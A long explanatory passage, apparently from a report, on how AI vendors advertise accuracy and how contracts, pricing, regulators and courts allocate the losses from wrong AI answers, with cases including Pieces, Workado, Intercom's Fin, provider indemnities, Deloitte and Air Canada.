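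Pieces also agreed not to make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, testing or monitoring, and not to hide financial arrangements with people who endorse its products. It must give current and future customers documentation that covers:

- the data or models used in training
- the intended purpose of the product
- known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk that an inaccurate output injures a patient
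- misuses that make errors or harm more likely, and how to prevent them

The company had to notify its directors and employees of the order and accept monitoring by the state. Healthcare Dive reports that the order lasts five years, but WilmerHale describes the ban on misrepresentation as permanent.

The settlement sets no maximum failure rate. Pieces could lawfully sell a product that produced a severe hallucination in one of every hundred summaries if it described the product accurately. Paxton's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), in the AI Incident Database, announced that Pieces would "accurately disclose the extent of its products' accuracy". But the company has to explain a metric only if it advertises one. If it stopped publishing error rates, it would still have to document known limitations, but the advertising rule would not require it to give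 hospitals a rate.

### The company's answer

Pieces denied any wrongdoing, both in the agreement and afterwards. It told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". In a statement reproduced in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. Pieces argued that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and concerned only how the company reported hallucination rates under its own classification system. It also argued that no evidence showed the public interest had ever been at risk.

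Pieces said it had signed the agreement to show leadership and to advance discussion of regulation, which it supported. It pointed out that the agreement carried no financial penalty and would expire after five years, which it called unusual, and that it could ask to end the agreement after one year. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces had given investigators an interview and extensive documents, including the evidence and calculations behind its rates.

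Pieces has a point about the press release. Paxton's office announced in one paragraph that its investigation had found deceptive claims, but in the next said only that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". The office gave no error rate of its own and did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that the true rate was above one in 100,000.

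But a hospital can't rely on the denial alone either, because a rate can be accurate under the vendor's definition and still mislead a buyer who assumes a broader one. The disclosure terms address that problem, and they would have been useful even if every number Pieces published was right.

Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and launched SmarterNotes, which combines note drafting with billing information. A hospital considering SmarterNotes would need error rates measured on it, since the earlier figures are for different software.

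### Workado, DoNotPay and the legal research tools

The law firm Goodwin concluded in *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement* (2024) that state regulators can act on AI claims under existing consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has taken the same kind of action nationally.

In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy. The FTC cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, little better than guessing if half the texts were AI-written. According to the FTC, Workado told customers it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing. The FTC's order, which became final that August, bars Workado from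 making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

Here the regulator had a competing measurement, which Paxton's office never published for Pieces. That measurement was also far easier to obtain, because a few hundred texts are enough to tell 98% from 53%, while checking a rate of one in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of outputs. The most extreme accuracy claims are therefore the hardest to disprove, so requiring the vendor to produce the evidence is more practical than leaving the regulator to find it.

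A week after the Texas settlement, the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The case centered on the FTC's allegation that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order of early 2025 bars it from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

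Researchers can also test such claims without a regulator. In *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put 202 legal questions to commercial research tools that search a legal database before they answer. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had told customers that its tools avoided hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool in 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated in 43%.

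LexisNexis's promise could be literally true despite that result. A linked citation can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it follows. LexisNexis could count such a citation as a success because the case exists, but a lawyer who relied on it in court would have a serious problem.

Refusals also mattered. Another Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. That left only about a fifth of its answers both correct and properly supported, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. A buyer who compared only the hallucination rates would have thought the two tools equally good.

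The questions were deliberately difficult, and some contained false premises, so the rates do not measure how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary work. Thomson Reuters replied that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which were based on how customers used it.

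## Intercom's Fin: charging per resolution and guaranteeing a rate

Advertising an accuracy rate puts little of a vendor's money at risk unless a regulator or a customer challenges the rate. Intercom, a San Francisco software company, ties its revenue to its product's success rate. Its customer-service agent, Fin, answers questions by chat, email and phone. The business that deploys Fin pays a list price of $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. Intercom also offers two guarantees, each worth up to $1 million. The company has renamed itself Fin, but its help pages still use the name Intercom. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy it for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026).

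### What counts as a resolution

Intercom recognises two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours, the waiting time given on Fin's pricing page. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period.

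Fin must have given an actual answer, so a greeting does not count, and neither does a clarifying question that the customer ignores. Intercom charges at most once per conversation. It normally charges nothing if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation over.

An exception applies when a business has set Fin to collect information before passing a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person but then stops replying without giving the information, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

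The rule that a customer's silence can count as a resolution is easy to overlook. Stripe, the payments company that supplies Intercom's billing software, got it wrong in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, which says Intercom charges only when the customer confirms that the answer helped. Another Stripe page correctly says Intercom also charges when the customer doesn't ask for more help.

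### A month of 10,000 conversations

Suppose the online furniture shop replaces its assistant with Fin, and its 10,000 monthly conversations end as follows.

| How the conversation ends | Conversations | Billed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms that the answer helped | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Customer leaves after an answer and does not return | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| Customer leaves after an answer but later returns to the same conversation for help | 300 | 0 |
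| Customer asks for a person, or Fin hands over | 2,500 | 0 |
| Customer leaves before getting an answer | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,700 |

The resolution rate is 67%, the same as the average across customers in Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). A business that uses Fin with another company's helpdesk software pays $49 a month, which includes 50 resolutions, and $0.99 for each additional resolution. The shop's bill is therefore $49 + 6,650 × $0.99, or $6,632.50.

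Suppose that 430 of the 4,300 customers who left had received a wrong answer and then either gave up or phoned the shop. Intercom would count all 430 as successes and charge $425.70 for them. Excluding them, the resolution rate would be 62.7%, and each real resolution would cost $1.06 instead of $0.99.

That overcharge is small, but the errors can cost far more. If 40 of those customers miss a refund deadline and lose $400 each, they lose $16,000 in total, compared with Intercom's fee of $39.60 for their conversations.

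A confirmed resolution can be wrong too, because the confirmation shows only that the customer believed the answer. A customer who is told she has 60 days to return a sofa, when she has 30, may well type "thanks" and discover the error when the shop refuses her refund. If she complains in the same conversation, Intercom takes 99 cents off the shop's bill.

The deduction also misses customers who return through another channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's forum, evidueMaker (2026) asked whether anyone had compared Fin's resolutions with later emails and phone calls, and was considering building a product to audit them. Nobody reported a measured rate, but one user who had audited Fin at about 2,000 conversations a month typically found only a handful of false resolutions. In most of those, Fin's answer was good and the customer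 had ignored or disliked it.

Another user said to make the comparison by matching customers across the systems, flagging anyone who made contact again within 72 hours, and reading a sample to separate new problems from old ones. A third said that when Fin handles refunds, the business should also check its payment records. A customer may leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way, even if the refund didn't go through.

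### Why the price might align the two sides

When Intercom launched Fin in 2023, buyers were reluctant to pay per conversation for a product that might not work while still paying their human staff. Charging per resolution moved part of that risk to Intercom. Aisling O'Reilly, its head of pricing, told the billing company Chargebee that Intercom's costs depend on how often Fin takes part in conversations, not how often it resolves them.

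If each conversation cost Intercom 50 cents to run, it would need to resolve about 50.5% of them to break even. At 40% it would lose about 10 cents per conversation, and at 67% it would make about 16 cents. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom initially expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, more than it charged. Fin later became profitable.

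Intercom argues in Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026) that the pricing made it improve Fin faster, because every failure meant lost revenue. It acknowledges that the pricing also makes customers' bills unpredictable. Rocket Money, a personal-finance company, has more than 60,000 support conversations a month, of which Fin resolves 68%. This costs at least $40,000 a month at the list price, and a busy season can raise the bill sharply. Intercom therefore lets customers buy a year's resolutions in advance and use them as needed.

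The Spanish blogger Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, objects that the company certifying the result gets paid for certifying it. The business pays the same whether a customer closes the chat satisfied or fed up.

Charging per resolution also rewards guessing. Intercom earns nothing when Fin hands a conversation over, so a wrong answer can't earn it any less. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in benchmarks that give no points for "I don't know". Under their scoring rule, Intercom would have to pay the shop nine times the price, or $8.91, for each wrong answer to make it worthwhile for Fin to answer only when more than 90% confident.

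There is no sign that Intercom tunes Fin to guess, and a business that catches it guessing can pause it or set stricter rules for handing conversations to a person. But per-resolution pricing alone protects the business mainly against visible failures, where a person has to take over. It protects much less against a wrong answer that the customer believes, which usually costs the business more.

O'Reilly told Stripe that Intercom relied on "basic rules" to track success and expected AI to check resolutions in future. Customers can open every conversation they paid for. At a minute each, reading the shop's 6,700 conversations would take about 112 hours. Reading a random sample of 300 would take five hours, and if about 10% were false resolutions, the shop could estimate that share to within three or four percentage points.

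### Intercom's replies to a complaint

*Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) started the longest public argument about these rules in January 2025. Its author is a customer whose company makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums, where a breakdown quickly leaves annoyed visitors queuing. If the company's staff stepped in as soon as Fin gave a venue the wrong instructions, Intercom billed the conversation as resolved. To avoid the charge, staff had to let the venue try the wrong steps and then ask for a person. During a server outage, each early reply from staff cost the company about a dollar.

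According to bosbeest, Intercom said that without this rule, a business could avoid paying by stepping in after every correct answer. That concern is reasonable, but a better remedy, suggested by another forum user, would be to let staff cancel the charge and to investigate accounts that do so unusually often.

Intercom's support engineers first recommended better documentation and instructions for Fin, but neither could have covered the outage in advance. One engineer later suggested pausing Fin during outages and posting a banner to warn customers. He also agreed that stepping in should count as good judgement, and he passed the complaint on internally.

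In May 2025, Intercom announced at an online event that it would no longer charge when a member of staff replied after Fin. It soon withdrew the statement in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread started by bosbeest (2025). Intercom apologised for describing its billing incorrectly and said it was considering feedback on how it measured resolutions. Under its current terms, it still charges for a conversation if Fin has answered and the customer has not asked for more help before a member of staff joins.

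In the second thread, bosbeest also reported an audit of four weeks of conversations. Intercom had marked 16 of the 40 conversations involving Fin as resolved, a rate of 40%. The customer judged that Fin had not solved nine of the 16, which leaves seven of the 40, or 17.5%. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake.) With only 16 cases, the share of false resolutions at this company could be from about 30% to 80%. The company's problems are also unusually hard to document, so a shop with routine questions about deliveries would probably do better.

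### From resolutions to outcomes

On 12 March 2026 Intercom began charging for "outcomes", a broader category that includes resolutions and procedure handoffs (Intercom, 2026). In a procedure handoff, Fin completes a set of steps the business designed, then passes the conversation to a person or an automated workflow. This also costs $0.99. For sales enquiries, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the business's criteria and passes them on, and $0.99 when it rules a prospect out.

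Darragh Curran, Intercom's chief technology officer, argued that full automation is not always the right result. A shop may want Fin to collect the order number and photographs of a damaged table but leave the refund to a person. Fin's work in such cases saves staff time, but Intercom previously did not charge for it.

Intercom charges the furniture shop 99 cents for a handover if the shop wrote the instruction for it into a particular procedure, but nothing if the shop wrote the same instruction into its general rules. If 1,000 of the shop's 2,500 handovers became procedure handoffs, its bill would rise by $990 while its resolution rate stayed at 67%.

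Intercom defines an outcome even more loosely for phone calls. An outcome occurs when a caller asks a question and gets at least one answer from Fin before the call ends. As worded, this includes calls where the caller hangs up in annoyance.

### What the two guarantees promise

Fin's website still advertised both guarantees in late October 2026.

| | Refund guarantee | 65% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
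| Who qualifies | New customers, except those on startup or promotional plans | Businesses in North America or Europe with over 250,000 conversations a month, using Intercom or Zendesk, that have not used another Fin promotion |
| Condition | The customer is not satisfied after at least 250 paid conversations | Resolution rate below 65% |
| Period | First 90 days | Not published |
| Remedy | Refund of Fin fees, up to $1 million | $1 million |

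To get a refund, the customer must cancel in writing within the 90 days. Intercom promises "no questions asked" on its website, but its *Fin Guarantee* (2025) allows it to reject a request made in bad faith and to withdraw the offer at any time. The furniture shop would get back about $19,900 for three months. A customer paying the list price would need more than a million resolutions in 90 days to reach the $1 million limit.

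The definition of "paid conversations" could matter to a customer for whom Fin works badly. If it means conversations that Intercom billed, a business with a 12% resolution rate would need about 2,100 conversations in total to qualify. The term may just exclude free trial conversations, which do not count according to Fin's help page.

The refund does not depend on any measured rate, so the shop can audit its own sample, apply its own threshold for wrong answers and cancel if Fin's error rate exceeds it, without having to persuade Intercom that the answers were wrong. But the refund covers only fees, so it does not compensate a customer who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer. The shop also loses this protection after 90 days, even if a later update makes Fin worse.

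Intercom set the guarantee's threshold at 65% because its own studies found that human agents resolve that share of conversations. Fin's website gives its average resolution rate as 76%, so Intercom presumably expects to pay rarely. Intercom had reported an average of 67% in March, rising by about one point a month, but Salesforce was already citing 76% in June. The 67% and 76% averages may therefore cover different groups of customers.

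The $1 million is a substantial remedy for a business with 250,000 conversations a month and a 64% resolution rate, equal to about six months of fees at the list price. A business at 65.1% would get nothing. Chance would rarely decide the result, because the margin of error for that many independent conversations is only about 0.2 percentage points.

The definitions matter much more. With the furniture shop's mix of conversations, Intercom would count 67% as resolved and pay nothing, while an audit that removed the false resolutions would find 62.7%. The result could also depend on which conversations are included in the total. If Fin takes part in 80% of a business's conversations and resolves 70% of those, it resolves 56% of all conversations. The public terms do not specify which rate applies, how long Intercom measures it or who checks the count. A signed contract may settle these points,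 and a buyer should check it before relying on the $1 million.

### Other vendors and the missing accuracy promise

Zendesk, a rival that also charges per resolution, waits 72 hours instead of 24. A language model then judges from the conversation whether the customer got what they asked for. Zendesk calls the conversation a "verified" resolution if it passes and a "contained" one if it does not. Atlassian, a software company, also uses a language model to judge conversations and requires a complete answer, according to its *About customer service agent resolutions*.

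This check should catch some customers who gave up. However, a judge that is given only the conversation cannot verify that the sofa's return period is 30 days rather than 60. Zendesk also still evaluates the outcomes it charges for. The differences also make prices hard to compare. In April 2026 HubSpot began charging $0.50 per resolved conversation, about half of Fin's price, but a buyer would need to run both products on the same conversations to know whether a real resolution costs half as much.

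Fini (2025), a smaller vendor, publishes more detailed guarantee terms than Intercom does for its 65% offer. New customers with at least a million support tickets a year can get a refund of 90 days of subscription fees if Fini misses its benchmarks. The benchmarks require Fini to resolve 90% of eligible queries, get higher satisfaction scores than human agents and respond within 30 seconds on average. The customer must let Fini handle at least 100,000 interactions and must claim within 30 business days after the period ends. Fraud reviews, legal escalations and some regulatory disputes do not count. The terms don't specify whether missing one benchmark is enough for a refund.

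None of Fini's benchmarks measures whether the answers are correct. No major vendor appears to publish a service-level agreement that promises a share of correct answers, either. In these contracts, software vendors commit to a measurable standard, commonly uptime (the share of time that a service is available), and usually offer a credit if they miss it.

Uptime is easier to guarantee than accuracy because software can record every outage, whereas people have to judge a sample of answers. Suppose the furniture shop's contract allows wrong answers in up to 2% of conversations, and reviewers from both companies check a random 400 each month. If the true rate were exactly 2%, they would find eight on average, but sometimes many more by chance. If the vendor owes a credit whenever they find 14 or more, a vendor with a 2% error rate would still owe one in about 3% of months, while a vendor with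 a 4% error rate would owe nothing in about 27% of months. A larger sample would make both mistakes less likely but cost more to review. The vendor would also have to bear the risk itself or insure the guarantee, because model providers generally disclaim the accuracy of their models' answers.

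## What model providers' contracts cover and exclude

A vendor that guaranteed correct answers would want its model provider to share the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services offer business customers some protection if a third party claims that a model's output infringes its copyright. None of their published AI indemnities covers an answer for being wrong. These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

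### The copyright indemnities

A model can reproduce passages from its training text. If the online furniture shop's assistant answers a question with three paragraphs from a rival's guide to leather care, the rival could sue the shop, even if nobody at the shop has seen the guide.

In autumn 2023 providers began competing to protect customers from copyright claims. Microsoft announced its commitment on 7 September and IBM on 28 September, and Google and OpenAI soon followed, according to the law firm Proskauer. Anthropic joined them near the end of the year (JD Supra, *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*).

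Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer that faces such a claim must report it promptly and cooperate. Anthropic picks the lawyers, runs the defence and pays any court judgment or settlement it has approved. The customer can refuse a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing. Anthropic covers claims about both its training data and outputs, and its general liability cap does not apply to these claims.

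Google Cloud likewise offers one indemnity for training data and another for generated output. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, cover output from ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The indemnity clause does not mention ChatGPT Business, the version for smaller teams.

OpenAI and AWS both refuse to pay in these situations:

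- The customer supplied infringing material, for example in a prompt.
- The customer switched off or ignored the provider's filters.
- The customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe.
- The claim concerns a trademark. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example, under a similar exception of Microsoft's, of an AI-generated logo that happens to resemble an existing one.

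OpenAI also excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere. Read literally, this could exclude a lot, since most deployers put a model's output into their own website or software. Anthropic's equivalent exception applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the combination. A copied passage would probably still be covered under that wording even if the deployer displayed it on its own page.

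The deployer also has to check that the indemnity covers the service it uses. In May 2026, AWS indemnified customers for output from a list of services, mostly Amazon's own models and products. AWS added three more services in August, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Other companies' models on Bedrock, AWS's service for accessing many models, come under separate terms, so a deployer that uses Claude through AWS has to look for protection in Anthropic's terms. Google's indemnity covers only services the customer pays for, not free use or use bought with credits, according to contract text in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

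TechTarget described Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, as outside the commitment. Microsoft later named it as a covered product, then removed that designation in June 2026, as the licensing consultancy SAMexpert noticed. A deployer that built its assistant while the tool was covered could easily have missed the removal.

For services whose safety settings customers can change, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* protects only customers who have put all the required safeguards in place. Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, expected few customers to meet the conditions. That may be too pessimistic for offices that use Copilot as Microsoft delivers it, because the extra requirements don't apply to customers who can't change the safety systems.

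### What the same contracts promise about accuracy

OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS take similar positions on wrong answers. The table is based on OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, Anthropic's commercial terms, and AWS's June 2026 customer agreement and its AI policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | Services materially match their documentation | None | None |
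| Accuracy of output | No guarantee | Expressly disclaimed | Services provided "as is"; policy warns of inaccurate output |
| Who must check output | Customer | Customer, who must also warn users | Customer |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Indirect losses, and lost profits, revenue, customers and goodwill |
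| General liability cap | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months for the services at fault |
| Indemnity for copyright in output | Uncapped | Uncapped | Uncapped, for listed services |

OpenAI has published a later version of its agreement, and ConductAtlas found that it still excluded indirect losses in August 2026. Microsoft's and Google Cloud's standard agreements also tie their general liability caps to a year's payments.

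OpenAI's promise about documentation is the closest any of the three comes to a performance warranty. A customer might have a claim if the documentation described a setting that forces every answer into a fixed format and the setting did not work. An answer that gives the wrong returns period is different, because the same agreement does not guarantee accurate output. A published test score is unlikely to help either, because the shop would have to show that the score counted as documentation and that its own customers' questions were a fair test of it.

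All three providers make the customer responsible for checking output, but their requirements differ. AWS describes model output as "probabilistic" and requires testing and human oversight when a customer uses AI for decisions about matters such as health, lending or government benefits. It also holds customers and their users responsible for any advice they give using its AI services. In a 2023 disclaimer for its Workspace office software, Google warned that generated output might be inaccurate and was not designed to meet a customer's legal obligations (Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*).

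Anthropic requires its customers to warn their users not to rely on Claude's factual statements without checking them independently. GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Claude, gives its users a similar warning, although the British government may well have negotiated its own contract.

OpenAI likewise makes customers responsible for what its personal agents, called dots, do and share on their behalf, including purchases. Customers must also supervise the agents in proportion to what could go wrong. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk uses in October 2026 to cover AI agents explicitly. Providers seem to be giving models more to do without taking on more of the losses.

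Changes to a model can raise a product's failure rate after the deployer has signed the contract. If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to leave. A few more wrong answers probably wouldn't count as reduced functionality. Five days is also little time to test an assistant, since the deployer would have to collect and grade several hundred answers to detect a rise in its error rate from 1% to 3%.

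### Claims against the provider

If an injured customer sues the model provider instead of the shop, the provider's contract may require the shop to pay for the provider's defence and any damages.

The customer's duty to indemnify the provider is broadest at AWS, where it covers third-party claims concerning the customer's use of the services. An OpenAI customer must cover claims related to any application it builds on the service. If a shop built an assistant on OpenAI's models and a shopper sued OpenAI over the assistant's bad advice, OpenAI could require the shop to cover the claim. Neither company's liability cap limits what the customer owes under these indemnities.

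Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims related to the data they put in, or to uses that break its usage policy or certain other restrictions. A faulty returns page that the shop gave to the model would probably count as the shop's data, but a date that Claude made up on its own might not. The distinction could be hard to prove, because an answer usually depends on both the model and the documents. A deployer could argue its case better if it logged the documents used for each answer.

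### A $2 million claim on a $200,000 contract

A company pays a model provider $200,000 a year for the model behind its assistant. A business customer sues the company for $2 million over something the assistant wrote. The provider's contract includes an uncapped copyright indemnity, gives no accuracy warranty, and caps its other liability at twelve months' fees. If the customer wins the full amount, how much the company can recover from the provider, leaving aside legal costs, depends on the kind of claim.

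| What the customer proves | Provider pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Output infringed copyright, and no exception applies | $2 million | Nothing |
| Output infringed copyright, but the deployer had disabled a required filter | Nothing | $2 million |
| Output was wrong, and the provider broke no promise | Nothing | $2 million |
| Output was wrong because the provider broke a promise, and the loss is recoverable | Up to $200,000 | At least $1.8 million |

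The third row is the most likely outcome for a wrong answer. The deployer recovers nothing in that case because the provider never promised that the answer would be right. Raising the cap to $2 million and changing nothing else would not help, because the cap only limits a claim that already exists.

Even the fourth row is optimistic, because the provider could argue that money the deployer paid to its own customer is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. Courts sometimes differ on what counts as an indirect loss, so a deployer concerned about this risk should ask for wording that names such payments as recoverable.

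The cap can also be much lower than $200,000. If the error happens three months after launch, the deployer may have paid only $50,000. AWS counts only payments for the services that caused the liability, so if $60,000 of the company's annual AWS bill went to the service at fault, the cap would be $60,000. OpenAI's cap applies to its total liability under the agreement, so the deployer could not recover another $200,000 for a second large claim in the same year.

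When using the break-even formula to choose a threshold, the deployer should therefore include almost all of a wrong answer's cost in C and assume that the provider will pay none of it. If the company expects one such $2 million claim every hundred years, that adds $20,000 a year to the cost of the product, or a tenth of the provider's fee.

### Why providers cover copyright but not accuracy

The usual explanation is that each party bears the risks it controls, and this fits the contracts fairly well. The provider chooses the training data and builds the filters that catch copied text, and a deployer can't inspect either in any detail. The deployer chooses the task, the documents the model consults and the people who check its work. Most exceptions to the copyright indemnities also concern things the customer did, such as entering someone else's text or turning a filter off.

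But control can't explain everything, because a model may invent a fact even when the deployer has given it good documents and sensible instructions, and only the provider can retrain it. If providers paid for some of those errors, they would have a stronger reason to reduce them. Under the present terms, the pressure on them comes from competition for customers. That pressure is real, but it rewards improvements that buyers can see.

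The provider charges much the same for an answer about a sofa as for one about a drug dose, though a mistake about the sofa might lose someone $400 and a mistake about the dose might kill someone. To price an accuracy indemnity, the provider would have to know what each customer does with the model and how well the customer checks the results, which the deployer knows or could find out. Copyright losses vary too, but they depend more on the copied work than on the deployer's business. In the United States, a rights-holder eligible for statutory damages usually gets between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

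Wrong answers are also far more common than copyright suits. The furniture shop's assistant gave 50,000 answers in a month, of which 500 were wrong, and 40 customers lost $400 each. If the model costs one cent per answer, the provider earned $500 from the shop that month. If the shop honoured the assistant's mistakes and the provider reimbursed it in full, the provider would pay $16,000, or 32 times that revenue. To cover this, the provider would have to charge at least 32 cents an answer, and the shop would then have little reason to correct its returns page.

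Providers also face the risk that one defect hits many customers at once. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers like the company in the $2 million example, who together pay it $2 billion a year. If each has an independent 1% chance of such a claim, the provider can expect about 100 claims totaling $200 million, which it could cover by charging about 10% more. But if a faulty update caused one claim each at a tenth of its customers, the claims would total $2 billion, a full year's revenue.

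This last argument should apply to copyright as well. A ruling that a model was unlawfully trained on millions of books could expose every business that uses it to claims, yet providers offer copyright indemnity without a cap. I suspect they do this because they expect to fight those cases anyway.

Authors and publishers have mostly sued the companies that train models, not the businesses that use them. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. One settlement can resolve many rights-holders' claims, but a faulty update would produce thousands of separate disputes about different answers.

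Microsoft's rivals matched its indemnity within months in 2023, which also suggests that the indemnities were partly a sales decision. A provider could similarly compete on accuracy by making a narrow promise, for instance that an update will not lower a customer's score on an agreed set of test questions by more than two points. The customer would be responsible for choosing the questions, and the provider could limit its liability to a refund of fees. Outcome guarantees such as the one for Intercom's Fin show that vendors closer to the final use will back a measured rate with money, though they do not yet do so for the correctness of answers.

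### How common the caps are

Like the large providers, most AI vendors cap their liability. In a 2025 article for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, the lawyer Olga Mack reported, using figures from the contract-analysis company TermScout, that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. These are shares of vendors, so a small startup may count as much as OpenAI, and standard contracts don't show what terms large customers negotiate.

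OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS belong to the more generous 38%, because their caps protect both sides. But OpenAI and AWS customers' broad indemnities fall outside the cap, so these customers are less protected than a survey that records only whether a cap exists would suggest.

### What public buyers ask for

Governments buy enough software to propose their own contract terms. Public bodies may choose to attach the EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, to their contracts. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version requires the supplier to provide an appropriate level of accuracy, and the parties record the accuracy levels and metrics in an annex.

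This would give a deployer a number that the supplier has agreed to, which the standard terms lack. A city buying a tool to rank housing applications could require in the contract that the tool classify at least 97% of a specified sample correctly. However, the clauses leave liability, payment and acceptance of the finished system to the rest of the contract. If the tool reaches only 94%, the city needs another clause to establish whether it can reject the tool, withhold payment or claim its losses.

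The US government has focused on how models should behave. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in reasonable time, the vendor has to pay for taking the system out of service.

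In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, proposed a standard AI clause that would make contractors responsible for their model providers' compliance. That reverses the usual arrangement, in which each company passes the risk to its customer. A contractor reselling another company's model would want a matching promise from the provider, and might not get one.

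Neither principle in the executive order sets a permitted error rate. Every model gives some false answers, so an agency could not sensibly treat each one as a breach. It would have to decide how many to allow, and a vendor would be wise to settle that number before signing.

### From the provider to the final customer

Most deployers buy a finished product from a vendor, and the vendor's contract may protect them less than the provider's contract protects the vendor. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, disclaims the accuracy of its AI output and excludes copyright claims over that output from its indemnity. A deployer with such a contract can't assume that the model provider's indemnity covers it, because the provider made that promise to the vendor.

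Warnings pass more easily from model provider to vendor to buyer. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that repeat, nearly word for word, Anthropic's notice about checking factual statements. The final buyer is responsible for checking but may have no right to see the vendor's test results.

In a rare public case of a customer recovering money for AI errors, the Australian government got money back from Deloitte. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid the consultancy about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

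Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, which disclosed the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ars Technica counted 141 sources in the original reference list and 127 in the new one. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Nobody seems to have agreed on an acceptable rate of false references in advance, and the department would have been very unlikely to agree to one. A consultancy's client pays for professional judgement and expects someone to have opened the sources. Checking 141 references at five minutes each would have taken less than 12 hours, a small cost on a contract of that size.

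Deloitte probably could not have passed the loss back to a model provider. The tool ran on the department's Microsoft cloud account and under its licence, so Deloitte may have had no contract with Microsoft for it. Even with a contract, Deloitte would have needed a warranty that the references were real. Deloitte, which had put its name on the report, refunded part of the fee. The refund did not compensate Rudge and others for the time they spent finding the errors.

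## Air Canada's chatbot and how the law judges the errors that remain

Contracts divide losses between the companies that sign them, but a customer who loses money by following a chatbot's wrong answer can still sue the deployer. The court then has to decide whether the deployer is responsible for the error. The best-known case of this kind involved less than C$1,000.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

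Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline discounts after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, under which the airline refused requests made after the trip.

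Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference.

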